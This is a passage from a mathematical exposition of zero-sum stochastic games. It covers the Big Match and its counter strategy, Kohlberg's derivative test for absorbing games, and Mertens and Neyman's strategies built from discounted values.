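or 0.4545 for $m=91$. By taking $m$ large enough, Player 2 can bring it as close to 0.45 as desired, so 0.45 is exactly what the strategy secures in the long run with $N=9$.

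### From the score to the points

The score gives Player 1 half a point for every stage before absorption, but Player 1 could actually win fewer points. The counter keeps the points from falling far behind the score, as they would if Player 2 mostly chose 1 and Player 1 went on predicting 0.

Take a match of $n$ stages, and let $A$ be the stage at which Player 1 absorbs, with $A=n+1$ if Player 1 never does. In the $A-1$ stages before absorption, Player 1 wins one point for each 0 that Player 2 chooses. The counter started at $N$ and cannot be below 0, so Player 2 has chosen at most $N$ more 1s than 0s. The number of 0s is therefore at least

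$$\frac{A-1-N}{2}.$$

The score for the same stages adds up to $(A-1)/2$, so the points are at most $N/2$ behind. From stage $A$ onwards, the points and the score agree exactly. The whole match therefore yields at least the sum of the scores minus $N/2$. Taking expectations and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\text{expected average}\ \ge\ \frac{N}{2(N+1)}-\frac{N}{2n}.$$

Renault proves this bound, and Laraki gives a slightly weaker one with $N+1$ in place of $N$ in the last term. The error is at most $N/(2n)$ whatever Player 2 does, so Player 2 cannot delay the guarantee beyond a fixed horizon. Without knowing $n$, Player 1 can choose $N$ to make the first term as close to 1/2 as desired. Together with Player 2's coin tossing, this proves that the Big Match has uniform value 1/2.

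The same strategy is good under discounting. Adding up the bounds for all lengths $T$, with the weights $T\lambda^2(1-\lambda)^{T-1}$ that turn averages into a discounted payoff, gives at least

$$\frac{N}{2(N+1)}-\frac{\lambda N}{2}.$$

With $N=9$ and λ = 0.001, this is 0.4455, and Player 1 doesn't need to know λ.

The guarantee also holds in a match that never ends. If Player 1 absorbs, the running average tends to the final score of 1 or 0. Otherwise, the number of 1s never exceeds the number of 0s by more than $N$, so the lower limit of the running averages is at least 1/2. Either way, the lower limit is at least the score the match settles on, and its expected value is at least $\frac{N}{2(N+1)}$. Hansen and colleagues therefore call the strategy ε-optimal in both the uniform and the limiting-average sense.

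### How large the starting counter must be

In an endless match, the guarantee falls short of 1/2 by $\frac{1}{2(N+1)}$. To keep the shortfall within ε, Player 1 needs

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}-1.$$

This means $N=9$ for ε = 0.05, $N=49$ for ε = 0.01 and $N=499$ for ε = 0.001.

In a finite match, the margin ε must also cover the term $N/(2n)$. Player 1 can allow ε/2 for each of the two losses by taking $N$ to be at least $1/\varepsilon-1$, and the guarantee then holds for every match of at least $N/\varepsilon$ stages. For ε = 0.01, the smallest such $N$ is 99, which requires at least 9,900 stages. If Player 1 always uses the smallest $N$, a margin ten times smaller requires a match about a hundred times longer.

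The table shows the average that the bound guarantees for three starting values. The bound gives nothing useful where the entry is 0.

| Starting counter | 100 stages | 1,000 stages | 10,000 stages | 1,000,000 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N=9$ | 0.405 | 0.446 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| $N=99$ | 0 | 0.446 | 0.490 | 0.495 |
| $N=999$ | 0 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.499 |

A larger starting value $N$ gives a higher bound only in longer games. For example, the bounds for $N=9$ and $N=99$ are equal at 1,000 stages, and after that the bound for 99 is higher. In a game of $n$ stages, the bound is highest when $N+1$ is about $\sqrt n$, and it is then about $1/\sqrt n$ below 1/2. A player who knew $n$ would do better with the optimal strategy for $n$ stages, which secures exactly 1/2.

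No starting value $N$ is best for games of every length. Raising $N$ always improves the long-run guarantee but lowers the initial probability of absorption, and in the limit Player 1 never absorbs and secures nothing.

### What the guarantee needs

Player 1 must see Player 2's choices to keep the counter. If Player 1 has no information about them, every strategy is in effect a Markov strategy and secures only 0. Yet Player 2 still cannot hold the payoff below 1/2, as Neyman shows with a short argument. Suppose we know the probability with which Player 2 will choose 1 at each stage. If it is never above 1/2, Player 1 can predict 0 forever and expect at least half a point at every stage. Otherwise, Player 1 can predict 0 until the first stage at which it is above 1/2, and predict 1 there. This also gives an expected payoff of at least 1/2 at every stage, and requires no observation. The match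 therefore has no uniform value, because Player 1 can secure only 0 and Player 2 can secure only 1/2. Laraki attributes this result to a 1992 paper by Jean-Michel Coulomb.

The guarantee also depends on counting the average from the first stage. Suppose $N=9$, the counter has reached a million, and Player 2 then chooses 1 a thousand times in a row. Player 1 absorbs during that run with a probability of only about one in a billion, and otherwise scores nothing for a thousand stages. The average since the start of the match barely changes, because Player 1 must already have won almost a million points for the counter to be so high. However, the average over those thousand stages alone is almost zero.

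Neyman proves that no other strategy avoids this problem. Suppose Player 2 chooses 1 independently at each stage with a small probability $p$. Whenever Player 1 absorbs, the chance of a win is $p$, so the total probability of absorbing with a win is at most $p$. But an infinite sequence of such choices contains runs of 1s of every length with probability one. During a long run late in the match, Player 1 scores almost nothing unless Player 1 has already absorbed with a win. Neyman uses this to show that for any strategy of Player 1 and any $\delta>0$, there is a fixed sequence of choices with ever longer runs over which Player 1's expected average tends to a limit below $\delta$. Player 2 cannot use such runs to defeat the counter strategy under the ordinary average. Each run has to be short compared with the stages before it, because otherwise the counter will fall far enough for Player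 1 to absorb.

### Other proofs

A second theorem in the 1968 paper gives another family of ε-optimal strategies. According to Hansen and colleagues, both families require Player 1 to remember only the difference between how many times Player 2 has made each of the two choices. In the strategy described above, the probability of absorbing depends only on that difference, while in the other family it can also depend on the stage number. Player 1 can therefore play near-optimally without knowing the stage number, though knowing only the stage number isn't enough, since Markov strategies fail. The difference has no upper limit, so Player 1 may need to remember larger and larger numbers as the match goes on.

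Coulomb (1997), in *A note on “Big-Match”*, gave another proof that the value exists, which takes five pages and which Coulomb calls very simple.

*Time-Dependent Blackwell Approachability and Application to Absorbing Games* (2023) adapts a different idea of Blackwell's, approachability, to prove that in an absorbing game each player has, for every ε, a strategy that is ε-optimal for every sufficiently long duration. Approachability concerns games in which the payoff at each stage is a list of numbers, and a player tries to steer the average list into a target set whatever the opponent does.

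## Kohlberg's theorem for games with absorbing states

The formula $1/(c+1)^2$ suits the payoffs of the Big Match. With other payoffs or more actions, it is not obvious how much Player 1 can secure or which strategies secure it. Kohlberg (1974), in *Repeated Games with Absorbing States*, answered both questions for every game with finitely many actions and a single non-absorbing state.

Kohlberg proved that the $n$-stage value $v_n$ always converges as $n$ grows. He also proved that if the information structure is symmetric, the infinitely repeated game has a value, and it equals $\lim v_n$. Symmetry implies that both players see both moves, because each player knows their own. Convergence of $v_n$ doesn't require symmetry, because players who know $n$ need to know only whether absorption has happened.

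### Too many candidates for the limit

For actions $i$ and $j$, let $g_{ij}$ be the stage payoff, $q_{ij}$ the probability of absorption, and $w_{ij}$ the permanent payoff if absorption occurs. Suppose that today's payoff has weight α and that the rest of the game is worth $f$ if play continues. The players then face a one-shot game with value

$$\Phi(\alpha,f)=\mathrm{val}\Big(\alpha\,g_{ij}+(1-\alpha)\big[q_{ij}w_{ij}+(1-q_{ij})f\big]\Big).$$

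The two recursions for long games become $v_\lambda=\Phi(\lambda,v_\lambda)$ and $v_{n+1}=\Phi\big(\tfrac1{n+1},v_n\big)$. The first argument of $\Phi$, α, goes to 0 as $\lambda\to0$ in the first recursion and as $n\to\infty$ in the second, so any limit $v$ must satisfy $v=\Phi(0,v)$.

This equation is not enough to find $v$, as Rosenberg and Sorin, in *An Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, point out, because the current payoffs have dropped out of it. In the Big Match, the table at α = 0 is

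| | Player 2 chooses 0 | Player 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 predicts 0** | $f$ | $f$ |
| **Player 1 predicts 1** | 0 | 1 |

For every $f$ between 0 and 1, the value of this table is $f$. Player 1 guarantees $f$ by predicting 0, and Player 2 keeps Player 1 from getting more by choosing 1 with probability at most $f$. Every number from 0 to 1 therefore solves the equation. If a correct prediction of 0 paid 100 points instead of 1, the table would be the same, but the limit value would rise from 1/2 to 100/101.

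### The marginal value of a matrix game

Kohlberg's solution was to look at how $\Phi(\alpha,f)$ changes when α is slightly above 0. This requires the derivative of a matrix game's value, for which Harlan Mills had published a formula in 1956. Let $A$ and $B$ be two tables of the same size, and let $O_1(A)$ and $O_2(A)$ be the sets of optimal mixed actions of the two players in $A$. Then

$$\lim_{\alpha\to0^+}\frac{\mathrm{val}(A+\alpha B)-\mathrm{val}(A)}{\alpha}=\max_{x\in O_1(A)}\ \min_{y\in O_2(A)}x^{\mathsf T}By.$$

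The limit is called the marginal value of $A$ with respect to $B$. When α is tiny, both players must play $A$ almost optimally, and $B$ affects only their choice among actions that are optimal in $A$.

To prove the formula, let $x_\alpha$ be optimal for Player 1 in $A+\alpha B$, and let $y$ be any optimal action for Player 2 in $A$. Against $y$, the action $x_\alpha$ earns at least $\mathrm{val}(A+\alpha B)$ in the first table and at most $\mathrm{val}(A)$ in the second. Subtracting gives

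$$\alpha\,x_\alpha^{\mathsf T}By\ \ge\ \mathrm{val}(A+\alpha B)-\mathrm{val}(A).$$

As α goes to 0, the actions $x_\alpha$ accumulate at an action that is optimal in $A$. The right-hand side of Mills's formula is therefore at least as large as any limit of the quotient on the left. The same argument with the players exchanged gives the opposite inequality.

In the Big Match, $A$ is the table above, and $B$ contains the stage payoff minus the corresponding entry of $A$:

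| | Player 2 chooses 0 | Player 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 predicts 0** | $1-f$ | $-f$ |
| **Player 1 predicts 1** | 0 | 0 |

For $f$ strictly between 0 and 1, Player 1's only optimal action in $A$ is to predict 0. Player 2 may choose 1 with any probability $y$ from 0 to $f$. The payoff in $B$ is then

$$(1-y)(1-f)-yf=1-f-y,$$

and Player 2 makes this as small as possible by taking $y=f$. The derivative is $1-2f$, which is zero at $f=1/2$, the value of the Big Match.

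### The derivative test

For a general absorbing game, let

$$\varphi(f)=\lim_{\alpha\to0^+}\frac{\Phi(\alpha,f)-f}{\alpha}.$$

Where $\Phi(0,f)=f$, Mills's formula gives this limit. The limit is $+\infty$ where $\Phi(0,f)>f$ and $-\infty$ where $\Phi(0,f)<f$. Kohlberg's theorem is that the limit value is the one point where φ changes from positive to negative.

There is only one such point, because raising $f$ by $d$ raises each entry of the one-shot table by at most $(1-\alpha)d$. The value of the table cannot rise by more than that, so

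$$\Phi(\alpha,f+d)-(f+d)\ \le\ \Phi(\alpha,f)-f-\alpha d.$$

Dividing by α and letting α go to 0 gives $\varphi(f+d)\le\varphi(f)-d$. Since φ is positive when $f$ is very low and negative when $f$ is very high, it changes sign exactly once, at some number $W$.

To see that $v_\lambda$ converges to $W$, let $f$ be any number above $W$. Then $\varphi(f)<0$, so $\Phi(\lambda,f)<f$ for all sufficiently small $\lambda$. By the inequality above, $\Phi(\lambda,f')<f'$ for every $f'>f$ too. The discounted value satisfies $\Phi(\lambda,v_\lambda)=v_\lambda$, so it is below $f$. Similarly, for any $f$ below $W$, $v_\lambda$ is above $f$ for all sufficiently small $\lambda$.

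For $v_n$, Rosenberg and Sorin use an induction. Take $f$ above $W$ again, and let $n$ be large enough that $\Phi\big(\tfrac1{n+1},f\big)<f$. If $v_n$ exceeds $f$ by $d_n$, then

$$v_{n+1}=\Phi\big(\tfrac1{n+1},f+d_n\big)\le f+\frac{n}{n+1}\,d_n.$$

So $(n+1)d_{n+1}\le n\,d_n$, and the excess is at most a constant divided by $n$. If $v_n$ is at or below $f$, the next value is below $f$ too. The same reasoning from below shows that $v_n$ converges to $W$.

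The derivative need not be zero at the limit value. In the stop-or-continue game, the table at α = 0 has value $1/(2-f)$ for $f<1$. This is larger than $f$, so $\varphi(f)=+\infty$. At $f=1$, Player 1's only optimal action is to continue, while both of Player 2's actions are optimal. Player 2 therefore continues, because that gives Player 1 less today. Player 1 receives 0 against a level of 1, so $\varphi(1)=-1$. Above 1, φ is $-\infty$. So φ changes sign at 1, the correct limit, although it is never zero.

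Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, later found a function with the same sign-change property for every finite zero-sum stochastic game. When the game has only one non-absorbing state, this function is the same as Kohlberg's.

### An example with three actions

In the following game, Top and Middle never lead to absorption. Bottom leads to absorption with probability 1/2 whatever Player 2 does. If absorption occurs, the Bottom payoff is permanent; otherwise it counts for that stage only.

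| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| **Bottom** (absorbs with probability 1/2) | 0* | 0* | 6* |

At α = 0, Top and Middle are worth $f$ in every column. Bottom is worth $f/2$ against Left and Centre and $3+f/2$ against Right. For $f$ between 0 and 6, Player 1's optimal actions are the mixtures of Top and Middle, and Player 2's are those that choose Right with probability at most $f/6$.

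Among these actions, the players now optimise today's payoff. Player 1 mixes Top and Middle equally, and Player 2 splits the remaining probability equally between Left and Centre. If Player 2 chooses Right with probability $y$, the expected stage payoff is $3(1-y)$. Player 2 takes $y=f/6$, which gives

$$\varphi(f)=3\Big(1-\frac f6\Big)-f=3-\frac{3f}{2}.$$

The sign changes at $f=2$, so the limit value is 2. Player 2 can limit Player 1's expected payoff to 2 by choosing each column with probability 1/3, since every row then has an expected payoff of 2 before and after absorption.

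Laraki gives a direct formula for the limit, in which Player 1 chooses a mixed action $x$ and also a rate for each risky action. A rate of $z$ means a probability of $z\lambda$ per stage in the discounted game. If $x$ itself does not absorb against a column, the discounted payoff there tends to

$$\frac{\text{stage payoff}+\text{absorption rate}\times\text{absorbing payoff}}{1+\text{absorption rate}}.$$

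Against a column where $x$ does absorb, the limit is the expected absorbing payoff. The limit value is the highest amount Player 1 can secure against every column. In the three-action game, Player 1 mixes Top and Middle equally and uses Bottom at rate $z$, so the absorption rate is $z/2$. The payoff is $3/(1+z/2)$ against Left or Centre and $3z/(1+z/2)$ against Right. Both equal 2 at $z=1$.

### From a counter to a running sum

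The test gives Player 1 a target but no strategy for reaching it in a game of unknown length. *The Big Match in Small Space* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký, 2016) explains that Kohlberg first found strategies for games that resemble the Big Match and then reduced every other absorbing game to one of these.

In a generalized Big Match game, Player 1 has two actions, continue and stop. Continuing never leads to absorption, while stopping does so with positive probability against every action of Player 2. Player 2 may have any finite number of actions, and the payoffs are arbitrary. Coulomb later named these games.

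The three-action game becomes a generalized Big Match game if Player 1 mixes Top and Middle equally whenever continuing. In the next table, the first row gives the expected stage payoff minus the target of 2, and the second gives the probability of absorption times (the absorbing payoff minus 2).

| | Left or Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Continue** | +1 | −2 |
| **Stop (Bottom)** | −1 | +2 |

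Hansen and colleagues call such a table the derived matrix game. When the target equals the value of the original game, the derived game has value 0, so Player 1 has a mixture of the two rows that gives at least 0 in every column. Whenever continuing yields less than the target, stopping must therefore yield a gain that compensates.

Player 1 can therefore keep a running sum of the entries in the first row. Suppose it starts at a whole number $m$, rises by 1 after Left or Centre, and falls by 2 after Right. At every stage, Player 1 uses Bottom with probability

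$$\frac{4}{m(m-1)},$$

where $m$ is now the current sum. If the sum falls to 2 or less, Player 1 uses Bottom at every stage until absorption.

Starting from 20, Player 1 first plays Bottom with probability 1/95. This probability falls to 1/105 after Left and rises to about 1/77 after Right. The Big Match counter works in the same way because, apart from its starting value, it is twice the running sum of each payoff minus 1/2.

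This rule secures an expected score of at least $2-4/m$, where the score is the absorbing payoff after absorption and 2 before it. Only half of Player 1's attempts to stop succeed, so absorption happens with probability $\frac{2}{m(m-1)}$, and play continues with probability $\frac{(m-2)(m+1)}{m(m-1)}$. After Left or Centre, absorption is worth 0, and the expected guarantee is

$$\frac{(m-2)(m+1)}{m(m-1)}\Big(2-\frac4{m+1}\Big)=2-\frac4m.$$

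After Right, absorption is worth 6, and the expected guarantee is

$$\frac{12}{m(m-1)}+\frac{(m-2)(m+1)}{m(m-1)}\Big(2-\frac4{m-2}\Big)=2-\frac4m.$$

When the sum is 2 or less, $2-4/m$ is at most 0, and Player 1 gets at least that much because no payoff is negative. The guarantee is thus a submartingale for every choice by Player 2, even if Player 2 reacts to Player 1's failed attempts to stop. Such failed attempts cannot occur in the original Big Match.

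The actual payoffs also stay close to the score. While Player 1 continues, the expected payoffs are 2 per stage plus the change in the running sum, which never falls below 1. A failed attempt to stop costs at most 3 more points, and the expected number of failures is at most 1. Over $n$ stages, Player 1 therefore averages at least

$$2-\frac4m-\frac{m+2}{n}.$$

With $m=40$ this is 1.89 for $n=4{,}200$, and it approaches 1.9 as $n$ grows.

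The guarantees match exactly here because the numbers are convenient. For an arbitrary generalized Big Match game, Hansen and colleagues use a counter that moves by the entries in the second row of the derived table with the sign reversed, so it goes up when stopping would lose and down when stopping would win. Above a certain level, each extra unit multiplies the probability of stopping by $1-\xi$, where ξ is small. Below that level, the probability stays at $\xi^4$.

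The proof bounds Player 1's losses one level of the counter at a time. Each time the counter rises through a level, Player 1 risks a loss, and each time it falls through that level, Player 1 has a chance of a win. Rises and falls through a given level alternate, and the probability of stopping is nearly the same each time. The possible losses and wins therefore almost balance, except for the first rise through each level above the starting point. The stopping probabilities at these first rises form a geometric series with a sum of about $\xi^4/\xi=\xi^3$, so together they add little to Player 1's expected loss.

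If the stage payoffs stay below the target in the long run, the counter keeps returning to low levels. Player 1 then repeatedly tries to stop with probability $\xi^4$, and absorption is certain to happen eventually.

### Reducing any absorbing game to a generalized Big Match

A general absorbing game may have neither a purely safe action nor one that always creates a risk of absorption. Kohlberg's reduction constructs two mixed actions for Player 1 that can take those roles. Hansen and colleagues give the following version.

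Player 1 chooses a target slightly below the limit value and subtracts it from every payoff. Since φ is positive at the target, there is a $\delta>0$ such that the one-shot game with weight $t$ on today's payoff and continuation value 0 is worth at least $\delta t$ for all sufficiently small $t>0$.

Let $x(t)$ be an optimal mixed action for Player 1 in that one-shot game. As $t$ goes to 0, $x(t)$ approaches a mixed action $x$ that is optimal when today's payoff has no weight. Player 1 fixes one very small $t$ and from then on uses only $x$ and $x(t)$.

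**Compare them in each column.** Against a given column, let $a$ be the probability that $x(t)$ leads to absorption, $w$ the expected absorbing payoff if it does, and $e$ the expected stage payoff if it does not. Both payoffs are relative to the target. Because $x(t)$ is optimal,

$$a\,w+(1-a)\,t\,e\ \ge\ \delta t.$$

There are then three possibilities:

- If $x$ already leads to absorption with positive probability, the expected absorbing payoff is at least the target, because $x$ is optimal at weight 0. The action $x(t)$ is so close to $x$ that it does almost as well. Player 2 can choose this column only a limited number of times before absorption is likely, and gains almost nothing from it.
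- If neither action leads to absorption, then $a=0$ and the inequality becomes $e\ge\delta$. The stage payoff is above the target under $x(t)$, and it is also at least the target under the nearby action $x$.
- If only $x(t)$ leads to absorption, then $x$ serves as continuing and $x(t)$ as stopping. Since $a$ is very small and $x(t)$ is close to $x$, the inequality implies that $aw+te'\ge0$, where $e'$ is the stage payoff under $x$. A mixture of the two rows of the derived table therefore gives at least 0.

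The columns where only $x(t)$ leads to absorption form a smaller game, a generalized Big Match whose value is at least the target. Player 1 uses the counter strategy for that game and leaves the counter unchanged whenever Player 2 chooses any other column.

In the three-action game, $x(t)$ uses Bottom with probability $t/(1+2t)$ and divides the rest equally between Top and Middle. Its limit $x$ never uses Bottom, so all three columns belong to the generalized Big Match. Using $x(t)$ amounts to using Bottom with a lower probability, which is why Player 1 could use Bottom itself as the stopping action above.

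Adding two more columns for Player 2 does not change the value. In the first, every row gives a payoff of 5 without absorption. Player 1 can leave the running sum unchanged there, because this column only gives Player 1 points. In the second, Top leads to certain absorption at 3, while Middle and Bottom give 0 without absorption. Against $x$, each time Player 2 plays this column, the game ends with probability 1/2 at a payoff of 3, which is better for Player 1 than 2. On average, only one stage with a payoff of 0 comes first.

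Mertens, Neyman and Rosenberg (2009), in *Absorbing Games with Compact Action Spaces*, get from the derivative test to a strategy without the reduction. They keep a running sum $s$ of actual payoffs minus the value $v$, add a small bonus of $5\varepsilon$ at each stage, and never let $s$ fall below a large constant $M$:

$$s_{k+1}=\max\{M,\ s_k+g_k-v+5\varepsilon\}.$$

At stage $k$, Player 1 plays an optimal action of the one-shot game in which today's payoff has weight $\lambda_k=1/s_k^2$ and the continuation value is $v-\varepsilon$. In the three-action game, Player 1 therefore plays Bottom with probability $1/(s_k^2+2)$. Player 1 is more patient after good payoffs and less patient after bad ones.

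### Computing the value and the strategy

Kohlberg's reduction shows that a suitable $t$ exists but not how small it must be. Hansen and colleagues turned the proof into an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of the input.

They first compute the limit value. Mills's formula can be written as a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear expression under linear constraints, for which polynomial-time methods exist. A computer can therefore find the sign of $\varphi(f)$ for any given $f$ and approximate the limit value by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. In the three-action game, the value lies between 0 and 6. $\varphi(f)$ is −1.5 at $f=3$, 0.75 at $f=1.5$ and −0.375 at $f=2.25$. After ten tests, the remaining interval is less than 0.006 wide. Each further binary digit of accuracy takes one more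 test.

An algorithm of this kind approximates the value because the exact value may be irrational. According to *Values of Absorbing Recursive Games Express All Real Algebraic Numbers* (2026), every real root of a polynomial with integer coefficients is the value of some absorbing game that pays nothing before absorption.

To find a small enough $t$, Hansen and colleagues use the fact that the probabilities in $x(t)$ can be written as ratios of polynomials in $t$. If the coefficients of a polynomial are whole numbers of size at most $H$, every non-zero root has size greater than $1/(2H)$. None of the relevant polynomials can therefore change sign between 0 and an explicit bound. For a table with $m$ rows whose entries are linear in $t$, with whole-number coefficients of at most τ binary digits, the same formula for $x(t)$ stays optimal for every positive $t$ up to

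$$t_0=\frac{1}{4\big((m+1)2^{\tau+1}\big)^{2(m+1)}}.$$

With three rows and three-digit coefficients, $t_0=2^{-50}$. To make $x(t)$ close enough to $x$ as well, $t$ must be smaller still.

The full reduction takes a game and an error margin ε and produces a generalized Big Match game with whole-number entries in its derived table. It allows ε/4 for each of four errors: approximating the value, rounding the payoffs, playing the generalized Big Match only near-optimally, and facing columns that the generalized Big Match leaves out. The entries can be enormous, but their number of digits grows only polynomially.

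Even if a strategy is quick to compute, Player 1 may need an extremely long game to benefit from it. When $t$ is near $2^{-50}$, for example, the action $x(t)$ may lead to absorption very rarely. Hansen and colleagues wanted the reduction mainly to extend low-memory strategies from the Big Match to all absorbing games, and the length of the game matters less for that purpose.

### Where the assumptions enter

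The derivative test uses only the payoffs and absorption probabilities, so what the players observe does not affect the limit value, but it does affect which strategies they can use. To update Kohlberg's counter, Player 1 must know which column Player 2 chose, and without this information even the Big Match has no uniform value. The rule of Mertens and colleagues requires Player 1 to see only the stage payoffs. *Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2018) states that a uniform value exists if the players observe either the actions or the stage payoffs.

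Kohlberg needs finitely many actions mainly for the reduction. Each column limits how large $t$ may be, and with finitely many columns Player 1 can choose a $t$ that satisfies every limit. The positive probabilities of absorption under $x$ also have a minimum, which limits how long Player 2 can exploit a column with low stage payoffs before absorption. With infinitely many columns, these limits and probabilities could come arbitrarily close to 0. The theorem still holds in many such games, since Rosenberg and Sorin's proof of the limit and the strategy of Mertens and colleagues both allow compact action sets, such as an interval.

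Both halves of the proof use the assumption that there is only one non-absorbing state. It makes $f$ a single number, so the limit value can be found using a decreasing function of one real variable. With several non-absorbing states, $f$ would have one number for each state, and raising one of them could change the players' best actions in all the others. The assumption also means that play changes state at most once. When Player 1 risks absorption, any change of state makes the payoff permanent, so the counter doesn't need to account for moves to another state where the players still have decisions to make.

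## Strategies built from discounted values: Mertens and Neyman

A game with several non-absorbing states has a separate discounted value for each. In 1976, Bewley and Kohlberg worked out how these values behave as λ goes to 0. Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman used this result to build near-optimal strategies for every finite zero-sum stochastic game. They circulated a complete proof as a discussion paper in 1980 and published it in a journal in 1981.

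Until then, as Mertens and Neyman recount, mathematicians had proved the existence of a value only for games of perfect information, irreducible games (where play can always get back to every state), the Big Match and Kohlberg's absorbing games.

### Discounted values as a series

Renault presents Bewley and Kohlberg's argument by writing Shapley's recursion as a finite list of polynomial inequalities. The unknowns are λ, the value $w(k)$ of each state, and the probabilities in both players' stationary strategies. For each state, Player 1's mixed action must earn at least $w(k)$ against every column of the one-shot table, and Player 2's must keep the payoff from every row at or below $w(k)$.

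The stop-or-continue game has only one unknown value, $w$. If Player 1 continues with probability $x$ and Player 2 with probability $y$, the inequalities are

$$x\ge w,\qquad 1-x+x(1-\lambda)w\ge w,\qquad y\le w,\qquad 1-y+y(1-\lambda)w\le w.$$

Some $x$ satisfies the first two conditions only if $(1-\lambda)w^2-2w+1\ge0$, and some $y$ satisfies the last two only if the same expression is at most 0. The expression must therefore equal 0, which is the equation that gave $v_\lambda=1/(1+\sqrt\lambda)$. This eliminates the strategies $x$ and $y$ and leaves a polynomial relation between $w$ and $\lambda$.

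By the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, we can eliminate unknowns in this way from any finite list of polynomial inequalities. It follows that, for all sufficiently small λ, each discounted value is a power series in some root of λ:

$$v_\lambda(k)=r_0(k)+r_1(k)\,\lambda^{1/M}+r_2(k)\,\lambda^{2/M}+\dots$$

In the stop-or-continue game, $M=2$ and the series is $1-\sqrt\lambda+\lambda-\lambda\sqrt\lambda+\dots$. Renault shows that in one-player games $v_\lambda$ is a ratio of two polynomials for small $\lambda$, so fractional powers appear only in games with an opponent.

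Bewley and Kohlberg's own proof, in *The Asymptotic Theory of Stochastic Games*, uses Tarski's principle that any elementary algebraic statement true of the real numbers is true of every real closed field. Series in fractional powers of an infinitely small positive quantity form such a field. The statement that every discounted game has a value and stationary optimal strategies is elementary, so it also holds when λ is that infinitely small quantity. The value and the optimal probabilities are then series in fractional powers of λ.

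As λ goes to 0, only the term $r_0(k)$ remains, so $v_\lambda$ converges. The series also implies that the slope of $v_\lambda$ near 0 is at most $C\lambda^{1/M-1}$ in absolute value, for some constant $C$. This bound may become infinite at 0, but the area under it is finite, so the rises and falls of $v_\lambda$ near 0 add up to a finite total. This property is called bounded variation. Convergence alone doesn't imply it. For example, $\lambda\sin(1/\lambda)$ converges to 0, but its rises and falls add up to infinity.

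Bounded variation also explains why $v_n$ has the same limit. Renault gives a short proof, which he credits to Neyman, that compares $v_n$ with the discounted value for $\lambda=1/n$. Let $e_n$ be the largest difference between the two over all states, and let $a_n$ be the largest change in the discounted value when λ goes from $1/n$ to $1/(n+1)$. Both values for $n+1$ come from one-shot tables with weight $1/(n+1)$ on today's payoff. The tables differ only in their continuation values, so

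$$(n+1)\,e_{n+1}\le n\,e_n+n\,a_n.$$

Since $e_1=0$, adding these inequalities gives

$$e_{m+1}\le\frac{a_1+2a_2+\dots+m\,a_m}{m+1}.$$

The numbers $a_n$ have a finite sum, so the later ones add little in total. Dividing by $m+1$ makes the contribution of any fixed number of early ones negligible as $m$ grows. So $e_m$ tends to 0. In the stop-or-continue game, the two values are already close at $n=3$, where $v_3$ is about 0.618 and the discounted value is about 0.634.

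The values $v_n$ need not have a series expansion in fractional powers of $n$. Renault mentions an example by Bewley and Kohlberg in which $v_n$ behaves like $(\ln n)/n$, which no such series can reproduce. Their paper *The Asymptotic Solution of a Recursion Equation Occurring in Stochastic Games* shows that such a series does approximate the total value of the $n$-stage game up to $\log n$.

### Which discount rate to play

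The series gives an optimal strategy for each small λ, but a player who doesn't know the length of the game still has to choose a λ. In the Big Match, any fixed λ gives a stationary strategy that secures only 0, and lowering λ on a fixed schedule gives a Markov strategy, which does no better. So λ has to depend on what has happened in the game.

Mertens and Neyman's Player 1 keeps an account of past payoffs and uses it to choose λ. In Renault's version, all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and Player 1 fixes a small ε. At stage $t$, with the game in state $k_t$, Player 1 plays an optimal mixed action of the $\lambda_t$-discounted game. After seeing the payoff $g_t$ and the next state $k_{t+1}$, Player 1 updates the account $d_t$:

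$$d_{t+1}=\max\big\{d_t+4\varepsilon+\big(g_t-v_{\lambda_t}(k_{t+1})\big),\ d_1\big\}.$$

The account rises when the payoff is above the value of the new state. Because it gets a bonus of $4\varepsilon$ at every stage, it falls only when the payoff is more than $4\varepsilon$ below that value, and it never drops below its starting level. The comparison depends on the new state, so a payoff of 0.3 is good if that state is worth 0.2 and bad if it is worth 0.6.

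A decreasing function $D$ links the account to the discount rate, with $D(\lambda_{t+1})=d_{t+1}$. A high account therefore means a small λ and a patient Player 1. Laraki explains that patience has to depend on results because a very small λ puts nearly all the weight on future opportunities, which a player whose payoffs stay low never gets to use. Player 1 should then raise λ and try for a good payoff now.

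To define $D$, let ψ be a function with a finite integral that bounds the slope of $v_\lambda$ in every state. Then

$$D(\lambda)=\frac{12}{\varepsilon}\int_\lambda^{\lambda_0}\frac{\psi(s)}{s}\,ds+\frac1{\sqrt\lambda}.$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is a rate below which the bound holds. The first term makes λ respond more slowly to the account wherever the discounted values change quickly. In the stop-or-continue game we can take $\psi(s)=1/(2\sqrt s)$, and $D(\lambda)$ is then $(12/\varepsilon+1)/\sqrt\lambda$ minus a constant. For ε = 0.1 the coefficient is 121, while it would be 1 if the values did not depend on λ. The account changes by at most 6 per stage, and with this $D$ the resulting change in λ moves the discounted value by at most $\varepsilon\lambda_t$.

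### The submartingale

Player 1's action is optimal in the $\lambda_t$-discounted game. Against any action by Player 2, therefore,

$$E\big[\lambda_t g_t+(1-\lambda_t)\,v_{\lambda_t}(k_{t+1})\big]\ge v_{\lambda_t}(k_t),$$

where the expectation is conditional on everything before stage $t$. Rearranging gives

$$E\big[v_{\lambda_t}(k_{t+1})\big]-v_{\lambda_t}(k_t)\ \ge\ -\lambda_t\,E\big[g_t-v_{\lambda_t}(k_{t+1})\big].$$

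If the expected payoff falls short of the target, the expected value of the state must rise by at least $\lambda_t$ times the shortfall. If the expected payoff exceeds the target, the expected value of the state may fall, but by at most $\lambda_t$ times the excess. Player 2 can therefore keep today's expected payoff below the target only by letting the game move to states that are, on average, worth more to Player 1.

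To combine payoffs and positions in one quantity, the proof gives each unit in the account a price equal to the discount rate at that level. Let $\varphi(\lambda)$ be the total price of all units above the current level:

$$\varphi(\lambda)=\int_{D(\lambda)}^{\infty}D^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

When the account rises by a small amount, φ falls by about $\lambda_t$ times that amount. Now consider

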